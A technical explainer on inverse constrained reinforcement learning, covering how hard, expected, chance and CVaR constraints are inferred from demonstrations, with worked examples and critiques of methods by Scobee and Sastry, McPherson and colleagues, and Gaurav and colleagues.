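# Inferring constraints that hold with some probability, under a risk measure, or at a chosen confidence level

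## Constraints, demonstrations and two kinds of uncertainty

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the limits that a person or program kept to while performing a task, using recordings of the performance. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the person or program is the demonstrator (most papers write "expert"). The learner already knows the reward the demonstrator was trying to maximise and lacks only the limits. For example, a driver wants to arrive soon but also keeps a distance from the car ahead, and the right distance changes with speed, traffic and weather. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a highway merge to show how hard such a limit is to write as a formula.

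Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a cartoon version. Two bridges lead towards a goal, and a lion occupies the one on the quicker route. The simulator in which a robot trains contains no lion, so the robot learns to take the quick route. A demonstrator who knows about the lion goes the long way round. Anyone who watches the demonstrator give up reward like this can infer that something rules out the quick bridge, without ever finding out what. (Later papers usually cite this work under Malik's name.)

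The early methods assume that the demonstrator never breaks the limit, but real demonstrators sometimes do. A careful driver occasionally brakes too late, a robot arm slips, and an operator may run a machine hot on purpose because she thinks a fault is unlikely enough. A learner with only a few recordings may also infer the wrong limit, even if the demonstrator was faultless. Both problems call for probability, but they need different mathematics.

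### The forward problem, the inverse problem and the loop

A Markov decision process is a model of decisions taken in sequence. At each step an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its record of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Altman set out in 1999, adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a budget $d$. Without the discount factor that many papers apply to later steps, the agent's problem is

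$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The forward problem is to find the policy given the reward, the cost and the budget. ICRL instead infers the cost from the reward and a set of trajectories from a policy that solves the forward problem.

Researchers fix the reward in advance, which is a strong assumption, because they could not otherwise identify the constraint. As Liu and colleagues point out, many different pairs of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. Even with a known reward, the cost and budget are not unique, because doubling both leaves the constraint unchanged. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) therefore fixes the budget and learns only the cost.

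Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, would represent the limit as a penalty in the reward. An example in the survey shows that a penalty and a ban can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour in a new environment. A short path through some state earns 10, a longer path that avoids the state earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer one. A ban on the state explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the short path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the longer path earns only 8, an agent with the penalty takes the short path, while an agent with the ban still avoids the state. Which agent is right depends on what the demonstrator had in mind, but for a safety rule the ban is usually the better guess.

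Almost every method in the field solves the inverse problem with the same loop. The learner starts with no constraint, or a random one, and solves the forward problem. It compares the resulting trajectories with the demonstrations, raises the constraint cost of behaviour that appears only in its own trajectories, and repeats until its policy matches the demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses this structure. Its outer optimisation trains the constraint as a classifier that separates the states the learned policy visits from those the demonstrator visits, and its inner optimisation finds a policy that maximises the known reward within that constraint. Each pass of the loop requires a full reinforcement-learning run. Anwar and colleagues reduce this computation by reusing trajectories from an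 older policy for several updates of the constraint, with weights to correct for the mismatch.

### The likelihood of a hard constraint

A hard constraint is a limit that every episode must respect. In its simplest form it is a set $F$ of forbidden state-action pairs that never occur. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the search for $F$ into a statistical problem by assuming the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, in which the demonstrator picks allowed trajectories with a probability that rises exponentially in their reward:

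$$P(\tau \mid F) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_F(\tau)}{Z(F)}, \qquad Z(F) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_F(\tau).$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory, and $\mathbb{1}_F(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids $F$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. The choices are random when $\beta = 0$ and become closer to optimal as $\beta$ grows. For $N$ independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of $N$ such terms.

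The reward is known and the demonstrations are given, so the numerators do not depend on $F$ as long as $F$ excludes none of the demonstrations. Only the normalising sum $Z(F)$ can change, and the likelihood rises as $Z(F)$ shrinks. It shrinks most when $F$ excludes trajectories with large exponential weights, which an unconstrained demonstrator would choose most often. The best $F$ therefore excludes the trajectories with the highest total probability for an unconstrained demonstrator, while allowing every demonstration.

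For example, if three routes have rewards 3, 2 and 0 and $\beta$ is 1, their weights are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. A demonstrator with no constraints would take the middle route 26% of the time. Suppose all ten demonstrations take it. Forbidding the worst route raises the middle route's probability only to 27%, because the demonstrator would rarely have taken the worst route anyway. Forbidding the best route raises it to 88%, which makes the full set of ten demonstrations about 200,000 times more likely than with no ban. The absence of visits to a high-reward place is therefore much stronger evidence of a ban than the absence of visits to a low-reward one.

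Forbidding both unused routes raises the probability to 100%, which shows a weakness of the approach. Adding an unvisited option to $F$ never lowers the likelihood, so an unchecked search ends by forbidding everything the demonstrator did not happen to do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy search that adds one forbidden state, action or feature of the environment at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability. The search stops when the next addition would bring predicted and observed behaviour only slightly closer together.

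On a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the search found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the goal in the bottom-right corner has no use for that move. A constraint affects behaviour only if it is binding, meaning the demonstrator could have earned more reward by breaking it. Scobee and Sastry also tested the search on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It located the obstacle's centre but missed some of its cells and added three spurious ones.

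Listing state-action pairs is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a feasibility function, a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ that outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and took the feasibility $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ of a trajectory to be the product over its steps. Let $g(\tau)$ be the gradient of $\log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$ with respect to the network's weights $\theta$. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations then has the gradient

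$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[g(\tau)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[g(\tau)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that solves the forward problem under the current constraint. The term on the left pushes up the feasibility of what the demonstrator did. The term on the right pushes down the feasibility of what the current policy does, and where the two behaviours coincide the pushes cancel. An extra penalty on low feasibility keeps the network from forbidding more than it must.

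Their tests, from 2020, used simulated robots barred from moving backwards past a line. The learned constraint let agents match the demonstrator, and so did a baseline adapted from imitation learning. The researchers then transferred the constraints from a four-legged "ant" to a point-like robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the ICRL constraint let the new agents reach the demonstrator's level, while the baselines forbade so much that the agents could not do the task. This is good evidence for learning a constraint separately from the reward, but the tests covered only one straight boundary and demonstrators who never crossed it.

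### One unlucky episode

The factor $\mathbb{1}_F(\tau)$ is either 1 or 0, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If one demonstration in 1,000 enters a forbidden state, the true constraint has likelihood zero and the learner must choose a less restrictive one. Scobee and Sastry state that their method may infer a less restrictive constraint unless every demonstration respects the true one perfectly. The failure is milder with a neural network because $\zeta_\theta$ never quite reaches zero, but the logarithm of a number near zero is still a very large penalty, and training soon leads the network to classify the state as safe.

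A competent demonstrator can meet the condition in a deterministic world, but has little chance of doing so when outcomes are partly random. Suppose each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental violation that no skill can remove, and the data consist of 100 episodes of 100 steps. The chance that no episode contains a violation is about 0.005%. Gaurav and colleagues conclude that hard constraints are inadequate in stochastic domains, where the probability of a violation rarely falls to zero.

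One option is to keep only the successful episodes. Scobee and Sastry sketch the corrected mathematics in an appendix, dropping the transitions that lead into forbidden states and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. But someone then has to know which episodes failed, which is close to knowing the constraint already, and the filtering discards any record of how often failures happen. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) handles random, continuous environments and treats the safety of unfamiliar states as a matter of probability, but it still assumes that the state-action pairs in the demonstrations are known to be safe.

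Randomness also distorts the maximum-entropy formula because the formula weights a whole trajectory by its reward, even when the reward came from luck. If a gamble gives a reward of 10 one time in a hundred, the trajectory "gamble and win" receives an enormous weight, as though the demonstrator could choose to win. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) corrects this with maximum causal entropy, a version of the model in which each choice depends only on the outcomes that have occurred so far. It also lets the demonstrator accept a small probability of entering a forbidden state at each step, and infers that probability along with the constraint.

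### Four kinds of limit

When accidents are possible, a limit has to apply to the whole distribution of outcomes. Let $C(\tau)=\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)$ be the cumulative cost of an episode. Four limits on $C(\tau)$ recur in the literature.

- Hard constraint: $C(\tau) \le d$ for every episode the policy can produce.
- Expected constraint: $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$.
- Chance constraint: $P(C(\tau) > d) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated rate.
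- CVaR constraint: $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, where conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes.

The expected constraint, which many papers call "soft", is the one built into the CMDP. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that it includes a hard constraint as a special case. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the average cost must be zero, which is possible only if every episode has zero cost.

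A chance constraint can apply to a step or to an episode. A 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps gives a 63% risk over the episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the episode form, in which the agent must stay inside a safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$, and notes that a suitable expected constraint can imply this form without being equivalent to it. For example, the expected number of steps outside the safe set is at least as large as the probability of ever leaving it, so keeping that number below $\delta$ also keeps the probability below $\delta$. The converse fails because an agent that rarely leaves but stays out for fifty steps each time has a small probability of leaving and a much larger expected number of steps outside.

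For CVaR there is a formula that avoids sorting the episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, known in finance as the value at risk. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses a formula of this kind to train policies under CVaR limits, and gives a similar method for chance constraints. The agent's state must include its accumulated cost, because the right action late in an episode depends on how much of the cost limit is left. A more recent paper on the forward problem, *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), trains simulated agents to earn reward under a CVaR limit on quantities such as velocity. *A Survey of Constraint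 Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the common formulations and the mathematical relations among them.

### The four limits on ten episodes

Gaurav and colleagues illustrate their limits with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". Suppose a demonstrator following some version of this rule records ten episodes, which we take for now to be the full distribution. Seven use no energy, and the other three use 2, 4 and 14 units.

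| Limit, with a budget of 3 | Value for the ten episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | highest cost 14 | broken |
| Expected | mean 20/10 = 2 | met |
| Chance | 2 of 10 over budget, 20% | met if the tolerated rate is 20% or more, broken at 10% |
| CVaR, tail fraction 20% | mean of the worst two, (4 + 14)/2 = 9 | broken |

The same behaviour can be acceptable under one rule and unacceptable under another. If the worst episode scored 140 instead of 14, the share of episodes over budget would stay at 20%, so a chance constraint would be unaffected, but the mean would rise to 14.6 and the CVaR to 72. Someone who cares only whether accidents happen can use a chance constraint, but someone who also cares how bad they are needs a limit on the mean or the CVaR.

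As the tail fraction shrinks, the CVaR limit moves from the expected limit towards the hard limit. At 100%, CVaR is the mean of all ten episodes, 2. At 10%, it is the value of the single worst episode, 14, so the limit is as strict as the hard one for this batch. With a budget of 3, a demonstrator who meets a CVaR limit at a 20% tail fraction also meets the expected limit and goes over budget in at most 20% of episodes.

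Papers define the subscript of CVaR differently, and the difference can change whether a batch of episodes appears to meet its budget. Here $\alpha$ is always the tail fraction, so a smaller value means more caution. Chow and colleagues describe CVaR as the average of the "worst-case $\alpha$-fraction of losses", but their formula divides by $1-\alpha$, so their $\alpha$ is a level, such as 0.8 for the worst 20%. For the ten episodes, their formula gives 9 at a level of 0.8, which exceeds the budget of 3. A reader who follows the text and enters 0.2 gets 2.5, the average of the worst eight episodes, and concludes that the batch is within budget.

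### What the demonstrator tolerates and what the learner knows

The tolerated rate $\delta$ and the tail fraction $\alpha$ describe the demonstrator and the world. They concern aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in events that more data cannot remove. If the true violation rate is 20%, a thousand more episodes will contain about 200 more violations.

Epistemic uncertainty is the learner's own ignorance, and it shrinks with more data. If two of ten episodes contain violations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%. With 200 violations in 1,000 episodes, it narrows to roughly 18% to 23%. The learner can also be uncertain about where the constraint lies, since a state that no demonstration comes near may be forbidden or merely out of the way. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues quantify epistemic uncertainty with a confidence level, which is the probability, given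 the demonstrations, that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. A user who asks for 90% wants the learner to be cautious when data are scarce. Their method reaches the chosen level by taking a low quantile of a distribution over how permissible a trajectory is.

A 90% confidence level therefore does not mean that violations are allowed in 10% of episodes. One can be 90% confident in a limit that allows no violations, or 99% confident that the demonstrator tolerated a 20% violation rate. The terminology makes the two easy to confuse. In reviewing earlier work, Gaurav and colleagues use "probabilistic constraints" both for limits that hold with high probability in the demonstrations and for methods that produce a probability distribution over which limit is the true one.

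Researchers disagree about what the demonstrator obeys. McPherson and colleagues assume a cap on the risk at each step. Others assume a limit on the average cost, on the share of episodes over budget, or on the worst episodes, and some replace the limit with an attitude to risk that shapes everything the demonstrator does. Other work treats the learner's own uncertainty as the main problem, and either lets a user choose the confidence level or has the agent plan under a belief about where the constraint lies. Approaches that involve a tolerated rate of violations depend on whether demonstrations can reveal that rate. This is in doubt because the ten episodes could have come from a demonstrator who kept the average cost under 3 or from one who accepted going over budget a fifth of the time.

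## A tolerated probability for each step

The simplest way to model a demonstrator who accepts some accidents is to cap the risk of each action, as McPherson and colleagues did in 2021. Their demonstrator knows how likely each action is to lead to each bad state, refuses any action that is too likely to lead to one of them, and chooses among the rest according to the reward. For example, a driver on ice might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of sliding onto the verge at each bend, but not one in ten.

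Let $B$ be the set of bad states, and give each state $x$ in $B$ a threshold $\psi(x)$ between 0 and 1. In state $s$ the demonstrator may take action $a$ only if

$$P(x \mid s,a) \le \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in B,$$

where $P(x \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $x$. A threshold of 0 forbids every action that could lead to $x$, and a threshold of 1 imposes no limit. The model can also forbid actions outright. Those bans need no threshold, because the demonstrator controls the action and only the resulting state is random. Let $W(s)$ be the set of actions that remain allowed in state $s$.

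The inequality applies to each bad state separately, so the total probability of reaching a bad state can exceed any single threshold. An action with a 10% chance of leading to each of three bad states meets a 10% threshold for each, but leads to one of them 30% of the time. Dividing a dangerous region into smaller cells therefore loosens the limit on entering the region unless the thresholds are lowered too.

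### Why the model uses causal entropy

To infer the constraint, the learner needs to predict how often a demonstrator would choose each allowed action. The maximum-entropy formula of Scobee and Sastry fails here because it rewards luck. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the fault to what the formula maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, the randomness in the demonstrator's choices and the randomness in how the world responds. A model that maximises the sum favours actions with uncertain results just because they are uncertain. Causal entropy keeps only the part that comes from the choices:

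$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Researchers still use maximum causal entropy. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of large populations of agents.

An example from Gleave and Toyer shows how much the choice matters. Two routes lead to a goal worth 1. The long route always arrives, while the shortcut arrives half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Suppose we extend the maximum-entropy formula by multiplying each trajectory's exponential weight by its probability. Without discounting, the long route has weight 2.72, the successful shortcut 1.36 and the failed shortcut almost nothing. The formula then predicts that the demonstrator reaches the goal by the shortcut a third of the time and almost never fails, which is impossible because half of all shortcut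 attempts fail. Under causal entropy, the shortcut is worth its average, −49.5, and the demonstrator takes it about once in $10^{22}$ tries.

This error would make a learner infer constraints that do not exist. If ten demonstrations all take the long route, the maximum-entropy formula gives them a joint probability of less than 2%, and a ban on the shortcut raises it to 100%. The learner would infer the ban, even though the −100 already explains why nobody takes the shortcut.

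The policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy follows from a recursion that runs backwards from the last step. With the factor $\beta$ absorbed into the reward,

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{x} P(x \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(x), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a \in W(s)} e^{Q_t(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and $V_t(s)$ is a smoothed maximum of those values over the allowed actions. The demonstrator picks an allowed action with probability $\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$. Random transitions affect these values only through an average over next states, so a risky action is valued by its average outcome.

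### Comparing constraints in one backward pass

Adding a constraint removes actions from $W$, which lowers the value $V_0$ at the start. This value replaces the logarithm of the normalising sum used in the deterministic method, so the best explanation of the demonstrations is the constraint that lowers $V_0$ most without forbidding anything the demonstrator did. McPherson and colleagues show that one run of the recursion is enough to find it, without a rerun for every candidate constraint.

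Let $V^0$ be the value under the constraints found so far and $V^+$ the value after adding one candidate. Define the value ratio

$$F_t(s) = e^{V^+_t(s) - V^0_t(s)},$$

which is 1 if the candidate makes no difference from $s$ onwards and falls towards 0 as the candidate excludes more of what the demonstrator would have done. Both recursions use the same reward and dynamics, so the values of an action that both allow differ only in what comes next:

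$$Q^+_t(s,a) - Q^0_t(s,a) = \sum_x P(x \mid s,a)\,\log F_{t+1}(x).$$

Substituting this into the definition of $V^+_t$ and dividing by $e^{V^0_t(s)}$ gives their Theorem 4.1:

$$F_t(s) = \sum_{a \in W^+(s)} \pi^0_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\Big(\sum_x P(x \mid s,a)\,\log F_{t+1}(x)\Big).$$

At the final step, $F$ is 1 everywhere. The other terms on the right-hand side come from the recursion for $V^0$, so a single backward pass computes $F$ for all candidates. The learner adds the candidate with the smallest $F_0$ at the start state, takes the enlarged set as the new base, and repeats the pass, as in the greedy search of the deterministic method.

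In a deterministic world the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so $F_0$ is the probability that a demonstrator without the new constraint would happen to obey it. In a random world the formula averages logarithms, so $F_0$ can be smaller than that probability.

McPherson and colleagues give the running time as $O(|X|^2(|X|+|A|))$ for $|X|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the same as for the deterministic method. There is one candidate per state and one per action, and each requires a sum over pairs of states. The formula omits the number of time steps and a further factor for the number of actions, both of which come from the loops in their algorithm. The computation is fast for a small grid, but a machine described by six quantities, each divided into ten cells, has a million states, for which the formula gives about $10^{18}$ operations.

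The ranking by $F_0$ is also less exact than the paper suggests. The paper states that a new constraint multiplies the probability of every demonstration by $1/F_0$, but Gleave and Toyer's derivation shows that this holds only on average. The log-probability of a recorded episode also includes, for each step, the difference between the average value of the next state and the value of the state actually reached. These differences cancel only over many episodes. The learner could correct for them with little extra computation, because the values of $F$ at later steps determine the policy under each candidate and therefore the exact probability of each recorded action.

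### Reading the threshold from the demonstrations

A lower threshold forbids more actions and can never raise $F_0$. The likelihood therefore always favours the lowest threshold that still permits everything the demonstrator did. The rule that follows is

$$\hat\psi(x) = \max\Big\{ \max_{(s,a)\ \text{demonstrated}} P(x \mid s,a),\;\; \max_{s}\, \min_{a}\, P(x \mid s,a) \Big\},$$

where $s$ in the second term ranges over the states from which some action can lead to $x$.

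The first term is the largest chance of entering $x$ among all the demonstrated actions. The learner computes this chance from its model of the dynamics rather than by counting accidents, so a demonstrator who slid into $x$ and one who took the same risk but stayed out produce the same estimate. One unlucky episode therefore doesn't rule out the true constraint, whereas it would under a hard ban.

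The second term is a floor that ensures no state from which $x$ is reachable loses all its actions because of the limit on $x$. Without it, a state with no allowed action would have $F = 0$, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and any action with a tiny chance of reaching that state would drop out of the sum. The ban would then spread backwards through the whole problem. Scobee and Sastry encountered such empty states in the deterministic case, where the agent can avoid them, and noted that their meaning is less clear when an agent can land in one by accident. The floor solves only part of the problem because it treats each bad state separately. If one action in some state risks $x$ and the only other action risks $y$, both floors are zero, and setting both thresholds to zero leaves the agent no allowed action in that state.

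(Liu and colleagues credit the threshold rule to a 2018 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and others on learning task specifications. McPherson and colleagues cite that paper only as an earlier use of causal entropy and derive the rule themselves.)

Suppose an operator sets a machine's speed once per job. The bad state is a jam, and the average rewards already include the cost of clearing one.

| Speed | Average reward | Chance of a jam | Predicted share of jobs, no constraint | Predicted share, threshold 8% |
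|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 30% | 67% | 0% |
| Medium | 1 | 8% | 24% | 73% |
| Slow | 0 | 1% | 9% | 27% |

In twenty recorded jobs the operator chose medium fifteen times and slow five times. The largest demonstrated chance of a jam is 8% and the floor is 1%, so the estimated threshold is 8%, which forbids the fast setting. Each job has only one step, so $F_0$ is the share of jobs that an unconstrained operator would have run at medium or slow, which is 33%. The constraint makes each recorded job about three times as probable, and all twenty together about three billion times as probable. If the plant also had an old machine that jams 12% of the time even at its slowest speed, the floor and the estimate would both rise to 12%.

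### The gridworld test

McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a small grid. The demonstrator could move in eight compass directions and tried, with some noise, to reach the goal by the shortest path. Each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven directions. According to the paper's text, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth addition. The first three additions raised the likelihood drastically, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The sixth addition was wrong, falling just outside the area that the demonstrations covered, while the true constraints further out remained undetected. As in the deterministic case, the demonstrations gave no evidence about places the demonstrator had no reason to approach.

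The experiment barely tests whether the learner can infer the tolerated probability, because the researchers set it to 0.25 for every true constraint and every candidate. The learner only had to find where the constraints were. It could not have inferred the threshold from this grid anyway. Each move has a 10% chance of slipping, spread over seven directions, so it enters a bad cell 90% of the time if aimed at it and about 1.4% of the time if aimed past it. Any threshold between 1.4% and 90% therefore forbids the same moves. For an ordinary cell inside this grid, the rule for $\hat\psi$ would return about 1.4% instead of the true 25%.

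The test is also easy because the researchers generated the demonstrations from the same model of choice that the learner assumes. It confirms that the backward pass can locate constraints when slips occur, but it does not show whether people limit their risk at each step.

### Unseen risks and careless actions

The grid shows a general bias. If the demonstrator has a threshold, no demonstrated risk exceeds it, so the largest demonstrated risk either equals the threshold or underestimates it. The recordings would look the same if the most the machine operator would accept were any chance of a jam from 8% to just under 30%. The difference has no effect on that machine. But on a new machine with a faster setting that jams 15% of the time, an agent with the learned threshold of 8% would refuse the setting, while an operator with a true tolerance of 25% would use it. A safety rule that is too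 cautious is usually better than one that is too lax, but the learned threshold is a lower bound on the operator's tolerance and a poor estimate of it.

The floor can instead make the threshold too high. If the operator avoids the old machine because it jams 12% of the time, the rule still sets the threshold at 12% or more, which is more than she accepts.

A careless mistake distorts the result more. Suppose the operator turned the dial too far and ran one of the twenty jobs at the fast setting. The largest demonstrated risk jumps to 30%, the threshold permits every speed, and the constraint disappears. The recordings are still strong evidence of a limit, because an operator without one would choose fast two thirds of the time, and the chance that she would do so at most once in twenty jobs is about one in 80 million. But the rule depends only on the riskiest action, not on how rarely it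 occurred. The model allows for noise in how well the demonstrator pursues the reward but assumes that she always keeps to the limit.

This all-or-nothing treatment of actions may be why a comparison table in the 2024 paper by Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues lists the method under "hard" constraints. The label is misleading, because a demonstrator with a positive threshold will sometimes end up in a bad state even when every action it takes is allowed. The constraint is hard only when $\psi(x)=0$. The table's other category, "soft", does not fit either, because the method caps the risk of each step rather than limiting an average.

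To apply the rule, the learner must also know the dynamics. If it has the jam rates wrong, it infers the wrong tolerance, and if it estimates them from recordings, sampling error also affects the threshold. Even if the learner has the right rates, the demonstrator may have assumed different ones. An operator who thinks the medium setting jams 1% of the time, when the true rate is 8%, has not shown that she accepts 8%. McPherson and colleagues leave the effect of such errors on the demonstrations for future work.

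Removing the need for discrete states has proved harder than they hoped. A follow-up by Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021), divided continuous motion into cells and recovered constraints on simulated pendulums. But it covered only deterministic dynamics, moving each cell to wherever a trajectory from its centre would land, so there are no probabilities for a threshold to limit. Two later methods for continuous problems keep the randomness and express the condition as an average. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) retains causal entropy but requires the quantities accumulated over an episode to match those in the demonstrations to within a budget. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains the agent to value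 actions in undemonstrated states below the demonstrated ones, on average over the random dynamics and the uncertainty about which states are safe.

### Risk that adds up over an episode

Even a correct per-step threshold is a poor guide to how often episodes contain a violation, because that also depends on how many steps carry the risk. With a 2% risk at each of 50 independent steps, about 64% of episodes contain a violation, compared with 2% when only one step carries the risk. To keep the risk of a 50-step episode at 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.1% per step.

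This matters for inference when the demonstrator limits the risk of the whole episode. Suppose she accepts a 5% chance of failure per job. On a job with one dangerous step she can accept 5% at that step, but on a job with fifty she must keep each near 0.1%. The rule applies the larger figure, 5%, to every step of every job. An agent that took a 5% risk at each dangerous step of the long job would fail 92% of the time. The learned threshold is therefore far too loose here, although it errs towards caution when the demonstrator limits the risk of each step.

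A per-step cap can also forbid the safer of two plans. Suppose a walker can cross a road once, with a 3% chance of an accident, or follow the verge for fifty steps, with a 2% chance at each step. A cap of 2% per step rules out the crossing and permits the verge, although the verge is about twenty times as likely to cause an accident over the whole walk.

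## A limit on the average cost, or on the share of episodes over budget

A walker who budgets for the whole walk can take the 3% crossing and refuse the verge. Expected and chance constraints also set a budget for the whole episode. Gaurav's doctoral thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (University of Waterloo, 2025), lists uses of both. Firms use expected constraints to limit the average resources their stock consumes, and streaming services use them to limit the average bitrate of a video. Engineers use chance constraints for highway merging, for keeping robots away from pedestrians and for running power grids. Gaurav notes that it is uncommon to learn a chance constraint from real demonstrations.

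Suppose a courier chooses between a toll road and a slow road on every trip. The toll road earns a reward of 10 and the slow road earns 6. The toll costs 10 euros, and her employer lets her spend an average of 3 euros a trip. Her best policy is to take the toll road on 30% of trips, which earns an average reward of 7.2. She then spends more than 3 euros on three trips in ten without breaking the rule. A learner that assumed a hard constraint would infer from the recorded trips that nothing forbids the toll road. A better learner has to infer her limit from the 30%, given the two rewards but not the toll or the employer's rule.

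### Learning a limit on the average

Gaurav and colleagues describe their 2022 method as the first to learn a limit of this kind. The user fixes the budget $d$. The learner keeps a list $\Pi$ of the policies it has tried, which starts empty, and alternates between two steps.

- Policy step: find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost within $d$ under the current cost function, and add it to $\Pi$.
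- Constraint step: choose the cost function that solves

$$\max_c \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[C(\tau)] \le d ,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The learner makes the cheapest policy on its list as expensive as it can without pushing the demonstrator's own average over budget.

In the courier example, suppose the user sets the budget at 3. The learner starts with no costs, so its first policy always takes the toll road. The constraint step then raises the cost of that road. The courier takes it on 30% of trips, so her average cost reaches the budget when the road's cost reaches 10. In the next policy step, the best policy within the budget also takes the toll road on 30% of trips. This matches the courier, so the loop stops.

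Gaurav and colleagues had to approximate both steps for larger problems. The learner has recordings of the demonstrator but not her policy, the list of policies can grow long, and the max-min problem is hard to solve. They therefore replace the lowest-cost policy on the list with a mixture of all the past policies that gives the most weight to those least like the demonstrator. To measure likeness, they train a normalising flow, a neural network that estimates how probable a state-action pair is in the demonstrations. A step counts as unlike the demonstrator if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the average for the demonstrations, and a trajectory's weight is its share of such steps. Without the weights, the mixture would contain many trajectories that resemble the demonstrator's, and the constraint step would push the cost of the same behaviour both up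 and down.

The constraint step then trains the cost network to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixture}}[C(\tau)] \;+\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[C(\tau)] - d\big).$$

The expression penalises the network only when the demonstrator's average cost exceeds the budget. They set $\lambda$ to 15 after finding that 1.5 was too weak. To train the policy, they alternate between ordinary reinforcement-learning updates, which increase the reward, and corrections that reduce the average cost whenever it exceeds the budget.

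The more common way to handle such limits is a Lagrangian method, which adjusts $\lambda$ automatically during training. When Gaurav and colleagues tried it for the constraint step on a small grid, $\lambda$ oscillated. The share of demonstrations that met the learned constraint rose at first and then fell. This did not happen with the fixed penalty. On the same grid, they found that learning could diverge or cycle without the mixture, and that the weights brought only a minor improvement.

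### What the convergence proof covers

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the exact version of the loop ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator always meets the current constraint, so each new policy earns at least as much reward as she does. Suppose the loop stopped at a different policy, and every policy on the list earned strictly more than the demonstrator. Then a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that her average cost equals the budget, would put every policy on the list over budget. The constraint step could have chosen this cost, so the loop would not have stopped.

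The proof requires a non-negative reward, a finite number of policies, and a demonstrator whose average reward no other policy matches. The last condition is hard to meet when policies can be random. If the courier also had a free back road with a reward of 3, a policy that took the toll road on 60% of trips and the back road on 40% would have an average reward of 7.2, the same as hers. The thesis doesn't list this condition, but its argument relies on it.

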